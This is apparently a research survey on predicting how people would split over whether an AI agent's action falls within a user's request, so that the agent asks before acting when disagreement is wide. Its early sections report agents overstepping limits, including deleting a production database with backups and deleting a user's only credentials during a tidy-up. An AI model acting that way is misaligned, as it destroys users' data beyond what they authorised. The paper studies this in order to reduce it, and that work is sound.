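# Predicting annotator disagreement to decide when an AI agent should ask before acting

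## What a scope decision is and what annotator disagreement measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user with tools such as a command line, an email account or a payment system. The user usually describes the task in a sentence or two. The scope of this request is the set of actions it covers, including those the user would take for granted, and an action outside the scope is overreach. Before each step, the agent makes a scope decision about whether to act, ask the user first, or leave the action undone.

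People who see the same request and the same action often disagree about whether the action is within scope. If a model could estimate how people would split over an action nobody has labelled, the agent could ask before acting when the split is wide and proceed when nearly everyone would approve.

### How agents act and what users leave unsaid

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind a typical coding agent. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an online service. A program called the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Users can set the harness to request approval for every action, allow low-risk edits automatically, or run everything without asking.

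Mistakes in this loop have real consequences, and *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists costly bookings, modified databases and irreversible commands among them. Ji and colleagues describe the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent instead acted on the live system, which the instruction had not told it to avoid, and deleted the company's production database along with its backups.

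Users rarely write such limits, because to list everything off limits they would have to foresee every mistake, and the list would soon be longer than the task description. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving the limits out. They wrote 76 harmless tasks in two versions that differed only in whether they included a block of text stating what the user consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running GLM-4.6, overreached in 0.0% of the tasks with the block and 17.1% (13 of 76) without it. With two other models in Claude Code, removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

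One task is a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. A cautious agent deletes the two junk files and asks about the rest. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five, including the only copy of a set of production credentials.

Qu and colleagues picked the 76 tasks by hand, and they describe the 17.1% figure as an upper bound for a sensitive group of cases. When they also varied the style of the prompt, the clutter in the directory and other features, the effect of removing the consent text shrank to 2.6 percentage points for the same agent and model, but its direction didn't change. These agents are better at respecting a written boundary than one they have to infer, and most real requests don't spell out the boundary.

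### Where the scope of a request ends

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut a real coding session midway, had a second model play the user from that point, and had a judge model score what the agent did next. Their instructions to the judge define the user's mandate as "the scope of action a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized". The literal request, explicit constraints, permissive phrases such as "do whatever it takes", and approvals from earlier in the session all count towards the mandate. For each doubtful action, the judge considers whether the task strictly required it, whether a reasonable user who read the full result would be surprised or annoyed, and whether it crossed a stated constraint or only an implicit expectation.

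Other researchers prefer more mechanical rules. *MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns phone agents, permits an agent to fill in a missing detail but not to add an operation. For example, an agent may look up a hotel's address in a booking confirmation to put it in a calendar entry, but the instruction "do what Ella tells you" does not by itself authorize a transfer to Ella's account. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is stricter. Across email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, the only unrequested change it allows is marking an email as read, and only when the agent also replies to that email, files it or otherwise handles it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses an expert's judgment as the standard instead of a reasonable user's, and treats any high-risk or scope-expanding action that "a professional would confirm first" as off limits.

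These standards will not always give the same answer, since a professional may insist on confirming an action that an ordinary user would allow without confirmation. The reasonable user is also hypothetical. If 60 of 100 actual people would approve an action and 40 would not, the definition does not settle which group is the reasonable one. Asking real people and counting their answers avoids this problem, but it gives a proportion instead of a yes-or-no answer. A person who labels actions in this way, for example as within or outside scope, is an annotator.

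### Permission and missing facts

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for testing when agents should ask, starts from the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Suppose the agent finds a thumbnail image that a program generated. It can move the file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Both actions are technically possible, but only moving the file to the trash is an obviously reasonable way to follow the instruction.

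An agent that pauses before the permanent deletion has every fact it needs but lacks permission. By contrast, an agent told to "Move the final report into the Archive folder" lacks a fact if two files are named final_report.pdf and the user edited both today. Answering "yes, go ahead" would not tell it which file to move. Pochampally therefore gives models separate responses for requesting permission and requesting a missing fact, in addition to acting and refusing. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and a majority chose the missing-fact response for eight of them, all among the twelve that Pochampally had built around a missing fact.

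Annotator disagreement about whether an action is within scope is relevant to whether the agent has permission to take it, but it is a poor way to detect missing facts. For example, annotators may all agree that nobody could tell which report the user meant.

Not every gap in a request calls for a question. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for model behaviour, says that models working as agents should fill in details by themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the Downloads case, the agent can decide by itself what order to go through the files in, but not how to dispose of them.

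### Measuring a split

Each of *n* annotators judges an action, answering 1 for "within scope" or 0 for "outside scope". The approval share *p* is the proportion of a population of annotators who would answer 1, and it is estimated by the proportion of 1s among the *n* answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses this set-up for yes-or-no labels in general and measures disagreement by the variance of the answers, *p*(1 − *p*). A common alternative is entropy, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Both measures are zero when everyone agrees and highest at *p* = 0.5.

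| Approval share *p* | Variance *p*(1 − *p*) | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two random annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.29 | 9.5% |

The last column is twice the variance. With only two possible answers, variance and entropy always rank actions in the same order, so the choice between them matters little unless a threshold set for one is applied to the other.

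Neither measure shows whether most annotators approve or reject an action. An action that 95% of annotators approve and one that 95% reject have the same disagreement, 0.0475, although an agent should treat them differently. The agent also needs *p*, because if it looked only at disagreement, it might permanently delete a file that nearly everyone wanted it to keep.

Small panels can miss disagreement. If the true approval share is 0.8, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time.

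Training data usually keeps only the majority answer, so a 60–40 split and a 100–0 split produce the same label. A soft label keeps the proportions. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on both kinds of label in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, using cross-entropy loss. For an action with *p* = 0.8 and a model output *q*, the soft-label loss is −0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.8. With the majority label, the loss is −log *q*, and training pushes *q* towards 1. On a set of sentence pairs with 100 annotators each, soft labels raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy from 0.130 to 0.284. This is still a weak correlation, and the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is quite different from judging scope.

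Calibration is the match between predicted and observed proportions. If a model predicts an approval share of 0.8, about 80% of annotators should approve. Researchers more often compare a model's confidence with the majority answer, but *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why this fails. If 100 actions each have an approval share of 0.8 and a model correctly predicts 0.8 for all of them, the majority approves every action. The model is then right 100% of the time at 80% confidence, so the standard measure gives it an error of 20 points even though its predictions are perfect. In the paper's test on real data, an oracle that returned the observed human proportions scored an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. The paper proposes comparing the predicted and observed distributions case by case, which for a yes-or-no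 question means measuring the gap between the predicted *p* and the observed one.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

The word "uncertainty" covers at least three different conditions in this literature, and only one of them is annotator disagreement.

A hundred annotators who see the same Downloads folder and the same proposed deletion may split evenly over it, even when they all have the full facts. Inspecting the file more closely will not change that.

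The model may lack knowledge, such as whether a program generated preview.png or the user drew it. Annotators who could see the file's history would agree, so it makes sense for the agent to check that history. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes a similar practical distinction for question answering, where a model should abstain or consult an outside source if it lacks knowledge, but ask the user if the input is ambiguous.

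The action may be risky, meaning that an error would be harmful or hard to undo. Risk can be high even when annotators agree. If the user writes "permanently delete the generated files", nearly everyone will judge the deletion within scope, but it is still irreversible. Annotators might also split over whether screenshots count as generated files when the agent only proposes to move them to the trash, and the user could undo a mistake in a few clicks.

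A single predicted number can fail to distinguish the first two conditions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner left with two hypotheses, that an event always happens or that it never does. If the learner finds both equally plausible, its average prediction is 0.5. Some definitions count this as the greatest possible lack of knowledge because the hypotheses contradict each other, while others count it as almost none because only two remain. In a scope decision, a prediction of *p* = 0.5 may mean that annotators would divide evenly, or that they would all agree but the model cannot tell on which answer. More labelled examples would change the prediction only in the second case.

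Textbooks separate uncertainty that more information can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot. Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that this division breaks down for an agent that can ask questions, because the answers give it new information. Adding annotators won't resolve an even split over permanent deletion, but one reply from the user can settle the question for that user. This helps explain why disagreement might be a cue for asking in particular.

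An agent's stated confidence has not proved a reliable predictor of whether the agent will succeed, which is a separate question from whether other people would approve of the action. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

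### The proposal in four steps

1. **Label.** Several annotators judge each of many actions as within or outside scope, and the dataset keeps all their answers.
2. **Predict.** A model learns from these labels to estimate the approval share for a new action. It can estimate the share directly, or it can work as a per-annotator model, which predicts how each named or described annotator would answer and then combines the answers.
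3. **Compare.** The agent checks the predicted split against a threshold, which ought to reflect the costs of a needless question and of a wrong action.
4. **Ask.** Where the split is too wide, the agent puts the action to the user before going ahead.

In the Downloads case, a predicted approval share of 0.95 for the trash would let the agent proceed, and 0.5 for permanent deletion would make it stop and ask. (Both figures are invented for illustration.)

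Researchers have tested the parts of this proposal separately, but no published agent appears to run all four steps on questions of scope. Pochampally collected labels about permission, but from only three annotators. Singh and colleagues predicted annotator splits for text and images. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) describes an early method similar to the comparison step, in which a text classifier abstains when its output is too far from an estimate of how a crowd would label the text. The distance between model and crowd differs somewhat from how divided the crowd is, and abstaining from a label is much simpler than interrupting a user.

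Joining the parts creates a risk of construct shift, a change in what the label means between the training data and the new data. Learning to predict when annotators disagree about politeness does not by itself teach a model to predict when they disagree about permission. A stricter threshold also lowers coverage, the proportion of cases the system decides by itself. If the threshold is too strict, the system over-asks, meaning it asks about actions the user would plainly have approved, such as moving a generated thumbnail to the trash.

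## How often people disagree about what an agent may do

A model can learn to predict disagreement between annotators only from labels that record it, and such labels are scarce for questions about what an agent may do. The closest match is DelegationBench, which has 156 scenarios, including one about the Downloads folder. It is small, but Pochampally released each annotator's answers as well as the majority answers, so readers can see where people disagreed and by how much.

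### The DelegationBench votes

Each scenario gives an instruction, a little context and one proposed action written as a tool call, such as a calendar update with a new start time. The annotator decides whether the agent should act, request permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, and the two versions in each pair are designed to differ in one feature. Twelve pairs vary whether the user requested the action, twelve vary how serious a mistake would be, twelve vary whether the user can undo the action, and twelve vary whether other people will see the result. The remaining 60 scenarios are mostly checks, including 16 paraphrases of other scenarios and the 12 cases with a missing fact.

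The three computer-science students worked without pay and without seeing any model's answers. Each labelled all 156 scenarios independently and in a different random order. All three gave the same response in 79 scenarios, two agreed in 70, and all three differed in the remaining 7.

Some of these disagreements matter little for a scope decision. If one annotator would ask for permission and another would refuse, both still want the agent to hold back. Pochampally gives agreement figures for each pair of annotators, and from these one can work out how the votes fell on the simpler question of whether to act:

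| Answers of the three annotators | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| All three would act | 44 |
| Split over whether to act | 53 |
| All three would hold back, with the same response | 35 |
| All three would hold back, with different responses | 24 |

The annotators disagreed about whether the agent may act in about a third of the scenarios. Two annotators picked at random would disagree 23% of the time.

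A raw rate like this depends on how common each answer is, so researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The formula is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement between annotators and *D*ₑ is the rate expected if the same votes were shuffled at random among the scenarios. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On whether to act, *D*ₒ is 0.226 and *D*ₑ is 0.496, so alpha is 0.543. Alpha falls to 0.437 across all four responses, because the annotators agreed more about whether the agent should hold back than about why.

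### When the request does not cover the action

The twelve scope pairs are the most relevant to this proposal. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting called Project Sync to 3 PM. The user asked for exactly this in one version, but in the other the user said, "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find."

The annotators cast 29 of 36 votes (80.6%) for acting when the request covered the action, and 19 of 36 (52.8%) when it didn't. That is a drop of 27.8 percentage points, while the rates of acting for the ten models that Pochampally tested fell by 78 to 100 points. In the calendar example, every model stopped acting, but most of the annotators would still have let the agent move the meeting.

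This result is surprising because the user had only asked for a report. Pochampally suggests that the annotators may have read the scope of a request more broadly than the design intended, and that three people are a small sample. The individual figures support the second point. One annotator accounted for seven of the net drop of ten votes, another for two, and the third for one. A different three students could easily have produced a much larger or smaller drop. An annotator may also have skimmed the instructions and looked mainly at the proposed action, which was identical in both versions.

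Majority labels would have hidden most of the change. Although the share of votes to act fell by 28 percentage points, the majority still favoured acting in eight of the twelve cases, only one fewer than before. The totals also imply that annotators disagreed about at least five of the twelve out-of-scope actions. A model trained on the majority labels would treat most of the twelve as plainly acceptable.

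A vote on whether to act can reflect an annotator's view of the risk as well as the scope of the user's request. Even when the user had requested the action, 7 of the 36 votes were against acting. An annotator may accept that the user asked for something and still want the agent to confirm it because a mistake would be serious. In the pairs that vary how serious a mistake would be, the majority chose to act in only 10% of the less serious versions and in none of the more serious ones. A dataset built for this proposal would be more useful if annotators answered separate questions about scope and risk.

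The consistency of the models' answers did not predict where the annotators disagreed. Each model answered every scenario five times. On average, all five answers matched in 81% of the scenarios where the annotators split two to one, and in 78% of those where they were unanimous.

### Why other benchmarks report more agreement

Annotators of agent behaviour usually agree more than this. In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), three people judged samples of what agents did when a task became risky. In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 216 complete agent runs on long computer tasks. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts classified single actions by phone agents at risky moments, such as when a payment screen appears.

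| Source | What annotators judged | People | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Whether the agent should act or hold back | 3 | 77% (α = 0.543) |
| Shang and colleagues | Whether an action was safe | 3 | 89% (α = 0.759) |
| Shang and colleagues | How far the agent's reasoning recognized the risk | 3 | 64% (α = 0.512) |
| Tang and colleagues | Whether the agent took the safe action, the unsafe one or neither | 2 | 86% (κ = 0.781) |
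| Chen and colleagues | Whether a run was safe, unsafe or a technical failure | 2 | 97% |

Kappa (κ) corrects for chance in a similar way. Shang and colleagues cite 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. Their safety labels meet this threshold, unlike the DelegationBench labels.

Much of the difference comes from written criteria. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user tells the agent to book a row of seats at a show "for the product leads". The criterion says that the agent must notice, before trying to book, that nobody has defined who the product leads are. The annotators only have to check whether the agent did so. Without the criterion, some people might reasonably want the agent to look up the team list and book the seats.

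*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 286 tasks a list of specific actions that count as overreach, and a judge decides whether the agent took any of them. A human annotator and an AI judge agreed on 97 of 100 runs. But whoever wrote each list had already settled the difficult question of where the agent's authorization ends. The tasks are also based on 44 real incidents in which an outside source had already described the agent's action as unauthorized, so borderline cases were less likely to be included.

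Expertise and clear harm probably also increase agreement. Tang and colleagues' two experts followed an explicit protocol for what a phone agent may do without asking again. In a typical case, a user asks for a song and the agent reaches a page that requires a paid subscription. Few people would want the agent to subscribe without checking. The experts agreed almost as often on 40 borderline outputs (85%) as on the 158 representative ones, which suggests that much of their agreement came from the protocol.

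The table's third row shows agreement on a vaguer judgment. Shang and colleagues asked annotators to place an agent's reasoning on a four-level scale, from no recognition of the risk to an explicit prediction of its consequences. Even with a written rubric, agreement fell to roughly the level of DelegationBench's four-way labels.

High agreement in these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that people agree about scope. It mostly measures whether people apply a written rule the same way, and an ordinary user's request doesn't come with a written rule.

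### How benchmarks discard disagreement

Most benchmarks need a single correct answer for each item, so their designers remove disagreement, most often by majority vote. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) had three annotators label 200 runs of coding agents on questions such as whether the agent had changed its environment more than the task required. It used the majority answer as the final label and scored AI judges against it.

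Adjudication, in which annotators or a further reviewer settle a disagreement, has the same effect. Tang and colleagues report agreement on their borderline outputs before adjudication, which at least preserves the rate. But the reviewers who checked the cases in the benchmark itself could see the initial label, so they may have accepted labels they would not have chosen independently.

Some researchers drop disputed items. When Chen and colleagues compared the AI judge with people, they left out the six of 216 runs on which their two annotators disagreed. Shang and colleagues use a panel of AI judges for their main results and exclude outputs on which the panel reaches no majority. Researchers also remove some disputable cases before anyone labels them. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, generated 100 candidate scenarios for each type of risk and removed those with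 serious quality or boundary problems.

These choices make sense for ranking models, since it would be unfair to mark a model wrong on a question that people cannot settle, but they are bad for training a predictor of disagreement, because the discarded items are the ones where the agent should ask. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use several human annotators for each run and examine uncertainty near the limits of authorization. Keeping the individual votes, as Pochampally did, takes almost no extra work once people have cast them.

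### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators can disagree for several reasons, and the agent should respond differently to each.

A vague request can cause disagreement. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a performer asks an agent to send the dates from a set of show records to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human annotator thought these extra details went beyond a narrow permission to send dates, while the AI judge treated them as ordinary context. Although they agreed about what the agent had sent, they disagreed about what "show dates" covers.

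This dispute was between one person and a model, so it does not show how a group of people would divide. The two may also have been answering slightly different questions. The task's list prohibited sending the full export, with unreleased recordings, guest lists and venue access codes, which would disclose far more than a venue name. Still, a short question to the performer would resolve a disagreement like this one.

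Annotators may also lack context. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115 about how they respond when a coding agent requests permission. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and the environment the agent was running in. A scenario of a few sentences omits much of this. One annotator may imagine that Project Sync is a private reminder, and another that it is a meeting with twenty guests. Adding the guest list to the scenario might remove the disagreement, and a deployed agent could often look it up.

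Other disagreements come from different preferences, and only the agent's own user can settle these. The practitioners' scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and people also make different choices about sharing data. In DelegationBench, one annotator chose to act in 61 scenarios and another in 76.

Finally, some votes may be careless. In three of the twelve DelegationBench scenarios with a missing fact, most annotators told the agent to act anyway, whereas all ten models requested the fact every time. One annotator also reported the highest possible confidence in 155 of 156 answers. Neither observation proves carelessness, since annotators may have expected the agent to work out the missing fact, and people use confidence scales differently. But a predictor trained on careless votes would learn to predict disagreement on scenarios that are tedious to read,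 and the agent would then ask needless questions.

The paraphrased scenarios give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement comes from annotators' own inconsistency. Annotators who saw the same scenario reworded gave the same response 83% of the time, while two annotators given the same wording agreed only 66% of the time. If random inconsistency were the only cause of disagreement, we would expect these figures to be similar. The gap suggests that people also differ from one another in lasting ways, although 16 paraphrases are a small sample and annotators may have remembered their earlier answers.

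A vote count mixes all of these causes. Researchers could partly separate them by repeating a few items, asking annotators for their reasons, and giving a second group more context to see whether the split shrinks.

### How many labels an action needs

Suppose a share *p* of a population approves of an action, and three annotators are drawn from that population independently at random. The probability that they are unanimous is *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³. If the population is evenly split, this is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, so one in four such actions looks settled.

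The table shows how often an action would look like a near-consensus under three simple rules.

| True approval share | 3 labels, all agree | 5 labels, all agree | 10 labels, at least 9 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 33% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 91% |

A two-to-one vote is not strong evidence of a real division either. If 80 of 100 actions have an approval share of 0.95 and the other 20 are evenly split, then with three annotators per action, about 11 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 will produce a two-to-one vote. More than 40% of the two-to-one votes would then be on actions that nearly everyone approves.

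Small panels also bias the measurement of disagreement. If *k* of *n* annotators approve, the obvious estimate of *p*(1 − *p*) is (*k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*n*). On average this comes out too low by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, which for three annotators means a third too low. The corrected estimate is

*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

It works because the expected value of *k*(*n* − *k*) equals *n*(*n* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*). It needs at least two labels, since a single label can't show disagreement.

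For DelegationBench, the corrected estimate is 1/3 for each of the 53 scenarios where annotators split over whether the agent should act, and 0 for the other 103. The average is 0.113, compared with 0.075 from the uncorrected formula. Only the average is meaningful, because true disagreement about a single action can never exceed 0.25, so an individual estimate of 1/3 cannot be correct.

Entropy has no equivalent correction. The expected value of any formula computed from *n* votes is a polynomial in *p*, and entropy is not, so no formula can equal the entropy on average for every *p*. If a dataset has only a few labels per action, variance is a safer target than entropy for a model that predicts disagreement directly.

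The number of labels needed per action depends on whether they are for training or testing. In training, a few labels per action can be enough if there are many actions. The soft-label loss is linear in the proportion of votes, so chance errors in those proportions tend to cancel out across similar actions. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to label more actions than to collect more labels for each one.

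Testing requires more labels per action, because the researcher has to know the true split for individual actions. Ten labels are a reasonable minimum for telling an even split from a near-consensus, but they often fail to identify an 80–20 split, as the table shows. Estimating an evenly split action's approval share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 labels. Singh and colleagues used sentence pairs with 100 annotators each, which meets this standard. Labeling DelegationBench's 156 scenarios would take 1,560 judgments at ten labels each, instead of 468, and about 15,000 at 96 each.

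All of this assumes that different people label different actions. But the same three students labelled every DelegationBench scenario, so their personal leanings do not average out as the number of scenarios grows. Drawing each action's annotators from a larger pool would fix this, as long as each person still labels enough actions for a per-annotator model to learn their habits.

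## Predicting the size of the disagreement directly

The simplest kind of predictor is trained on many actions, each with votes from several annotators. Unlike a per-annotator model, it doesn't need a record of who cast each vote. Given an unlabelled action, it outputs either the share of annotators who would approve it or a single score for how much they would disagree. Xu and Jurgens (2026) call this direct disagreement modelling in *Beyond Consensus*.

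### Inputs, targets and losses

For a scope decision, the input would be the text of the user's request, the relevant context and the proposed action. An encoder network turns this text into a list of numbers, and a small network on top converts those numbers into a prediction. Training compares the prediction with a target computed from the annotators' votes, and researchers can choose among three targets. Here *k* is the number of the *n* annotators who approved the action, *q* is the model's predicted approval share and *s* is its predicted disagreement score.

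| Target | Loss for one action | What the model learns to output |
|---|---|---|
| Approval share, as a number | (*k*/*n* − *q*)² | *p* |
| Approval share, as a soft label | −(*k*/*n*) log *q* − (1 − *k*/*n*) log(1 − *q*) | *p* |
| Disagreement score | (*k*(*n* − *k*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) − *s*)² | *p*(1 − *p*) |

Squared error and cross-entropy are both minimized by predicting *p*, but they penalize mistakes differently. Suppose the true share is 0.8 and the model outputs 0.99. Squared error gives this the same penalty as outputting 0.69 when the true share is 0.5, because both predictions miss by 0.19. Cross-entropy penalizes the 0.99 more than five times as heavily as the 0.69, after subtracting the lowest possible loss in each case. This helps here because an agent would act on 0.99 without asking.

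An agent that uses a disagreement score still needs *p*, and computing the score requires at least two votes per action. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) decided against predicting such a score for a tool that flags disputed Reddit comments, because moderation logs mostly record one moderator's decision per comment. A log of users approving or denying an agent's actions would have the same limitation.

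A model can learn *p* from single votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on one randomly drawn vote per picture, redrawing it on each pass through the data. If 80% of annotators approve, the loss is −log *q* in 80% of draws and −log(1 − *q*) in the rest, which averages to the soft-label loss. With all the votes available (about 50 per picture), drawing single votes and training on soft labels performed equally well. With only five votes per picture, drawing single votes gave a lower test loss (0.560 against 0.586), and the gain was larger where those five votes misrepresented the full set. The comparison used only five training runs per method, but the technique is easy to try on a small scope dataset.

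Soft labels also help when each text has few votes. On a politeness dataset with an average of 6.7 annotators per text, Singh and colleagues found that training on soft labels instead of majority labels reduced the KL divergence between the predictions and the observed votes by 16%. KL divergence here is the soft-label loss minus its lowest possible value. Accuracy stayed at 52%.

### When annotators know more than the model

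In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) prove that if the annotators have information that the model lacks, it matters whether one predicts *p*(1 − *p*) directly or predicts *p* and calculates *p*(1 − *p*) from it.

Suppose a program generated half of all files called preview.png and users drew the other half. Annotators, who can see each file's history, unanimously approve deleting the generated files and unanimously reject deleting the drawings. The model receives only the file name, so its best estimate of the approval share is 0.5. Calculating disagreement from that estimate gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value, although the annotators agree about every file. If the model is instead trained directly on disagreement scores, every target is 0, so it correctly learns to output 0.

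The general proof uses Jensen's inequality. Let *x* be what the model receives. Among actions with the same *x*, the approval share *p* may vary, and *m* is its average. A model that predicts the approval share will output *m*, which leads to a disagreement of *m*(1 − *m*). The true average disagreement is E[*p*(1 − *p*) | *x*]. The function *p*(1 − *p*) is concave, meaning that its graph arches upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. The derived score is therefore too high whenever *p* varies among actions that look alike, and the excess is exactly the variance of *p*:

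*m*(1 − *m*) − E[*p*(1 − *p*) | *x*] = E[*p*² | *x*] − *m*² = Var(*p* | *x*)

If half the actions have an approval share of 0.9 and half 0.3, then *m* is 0.6 and the derived score is 0.24. The true average is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15, and the difference of 0.09 is the variance of the approval shares. Direct prediction doesn't have this bias, but it is right only on average across actions that look alike and may be wrong about each one.

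On the DelegationBench votes, the excess could be more than half of the derived score. A model that could not tell the scenarios apart would give a derived disagreement of about 0.248, while the average disagreement within a scenario is only 0.113. The rest would reflect differences between scenarios.

### The test on eye photographs

Raghu and colleagues tested both methods on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy. Each photograph typically had one to three grades. The indirect model learned to predict the distribution of grades, and the researchers computed a disagreement score from that prediction. The direct model learned to classify each photograph as high or low in disagreement.

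The table gives the best result for each method as an AUC, the chance that a model scores a random high-disagreement photograph above a random low-disagreement one. Guessing would give 50%. The last row uses a separate set of photographs that three doctors had discussed until they agreed.

| What the model had to detect | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Widely spread grades | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Any substantial chance that two doctors' grades differ | 76.6% | 78.1% |
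| Majority grade differs from the consensus | 79.0% | 81.0% |

The researchers also ranked the photographs in this set by how far the individual grades were from the consensus. The direct models' rankings were about as accurate as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the indirect models' rankings were about as accurate as one based on four.

These gains are modest, and hidden information may not explain all of them. In an artificial test, Raghu and colleagues blurred pictures and sampled more varied labels for the blurrier ones. No information was hidden from the model, but direct prediction still outperformed indirect prediction by 12 points on one dataset and 6 on another. The direct method was also sensitive to the choice of target. Regressing on the raw disagreement scores with squared error worked poorly. Replacing the high-or-low labels with soft targets reduced the AUC for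 differing grades from 78.1% to 76.3%, slightly below the best indirect model.

### Which number an agent needs

The proof assumes the goal is to predict how much annotators disagree. This makes sense in the medical case because a doctor with the patient's full record makes the decision. If every doctor would give the same diagnosis, a second opinion adds little, even if the model could not have guessed the diagnosis.

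An agent makes the decision itself. With preview.png, the direct model correctly predicts no disagreement, so an agent that asks only when disagreement is high would delete the file. In half of such cases, every annotator would have objected. With the indirect score of 0.25, the agent would have stopped. Raghu and colleagues count that score as bias, but it reflects the agent not knowing whether the file is the user's drawing, which is a good reason not to delete it.

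The agent would still benefit from knowing how much of the 0.25 is ignorance, since it could resolve that part by checking the file's history instead of asking. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows that two votes per case are enough to separate ignorance from disagreement. With one vote per file, files called preview.png would get half approvals and half rejections whether people were evenly divided on each file or agreed about each one but the files differed. With two independent votes per file, the two annotators would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

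A model can learn this by predicting pairs of votes, as *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes. The average disagreement is half the predicted chance that two annotators disagree. The variance of *p* among actions the model cannot tell apart is the predicted chance that both approve, minus *m*².

| Actions that look alike to the model | *m* | Chance that two annotators disagree | Average disagreement | Variance of *p* |
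|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evenly split | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half approved by everyone, half rejected by everyone | 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half with *p* = 0.9, half with *p* = 0.3 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Johnson and colleagues tested their models on pictures with more than 50 labels each. Their best pair model estimated its own average squared error at 0.054, close to the true value of 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks, a common way to estimate a model's own uncertainty, gave an estimate of 0.014 when its true error was 0.053.

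They also tried the method on a simple game in which the player can take a shortcut across a frozen lake, but a random patch of ice is unsafe in each round. The model learned from experts who always knew where the patch was, while the model itself was told only half the time. When it wasn't told, a rule based on the pair predictions made it reject routes that might cross the patch and choose a safe one. The agent has a similar problem with preview.png, but it can also look for the missing information or ask for it.

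In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model propose several interpretations of the user's goal and predict the next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If the next action remains uncertain within each interpretation, the agent uses its tools to check. On simulated customer-service tasks, this method reached a success rate of 28.17%, 4.57 percentage points above the best earlier method, and took 2.17 fewer steps. The researchers also classified 19,022 steps from such tasks and found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned the outside world and 10.9% concerned the user. This suggests that an agent that asks whenever *q* is near 0.5 would often ask for things it could look up, though the share would probably differ for an agent working in someone's personal files.

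Li and colleagues detect ambiguity in the user's goal with the same entropy formula that Ahdritz and colleagues use to measure what a model does not know. The formula measures how much predictions vary across a set of possibilities. The agent should ask the user when those possibilities are goals the user might have, and inspect the file when they are possible facts about the file.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompted agents to report their confidence in the next action separately from how incomplete the user's request was. On simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, this improved the F1 score for asking by 73% over a single confidence number, averaged across five models. F1 falls both when an agent asks needlessly and when it fails to ask when it should.

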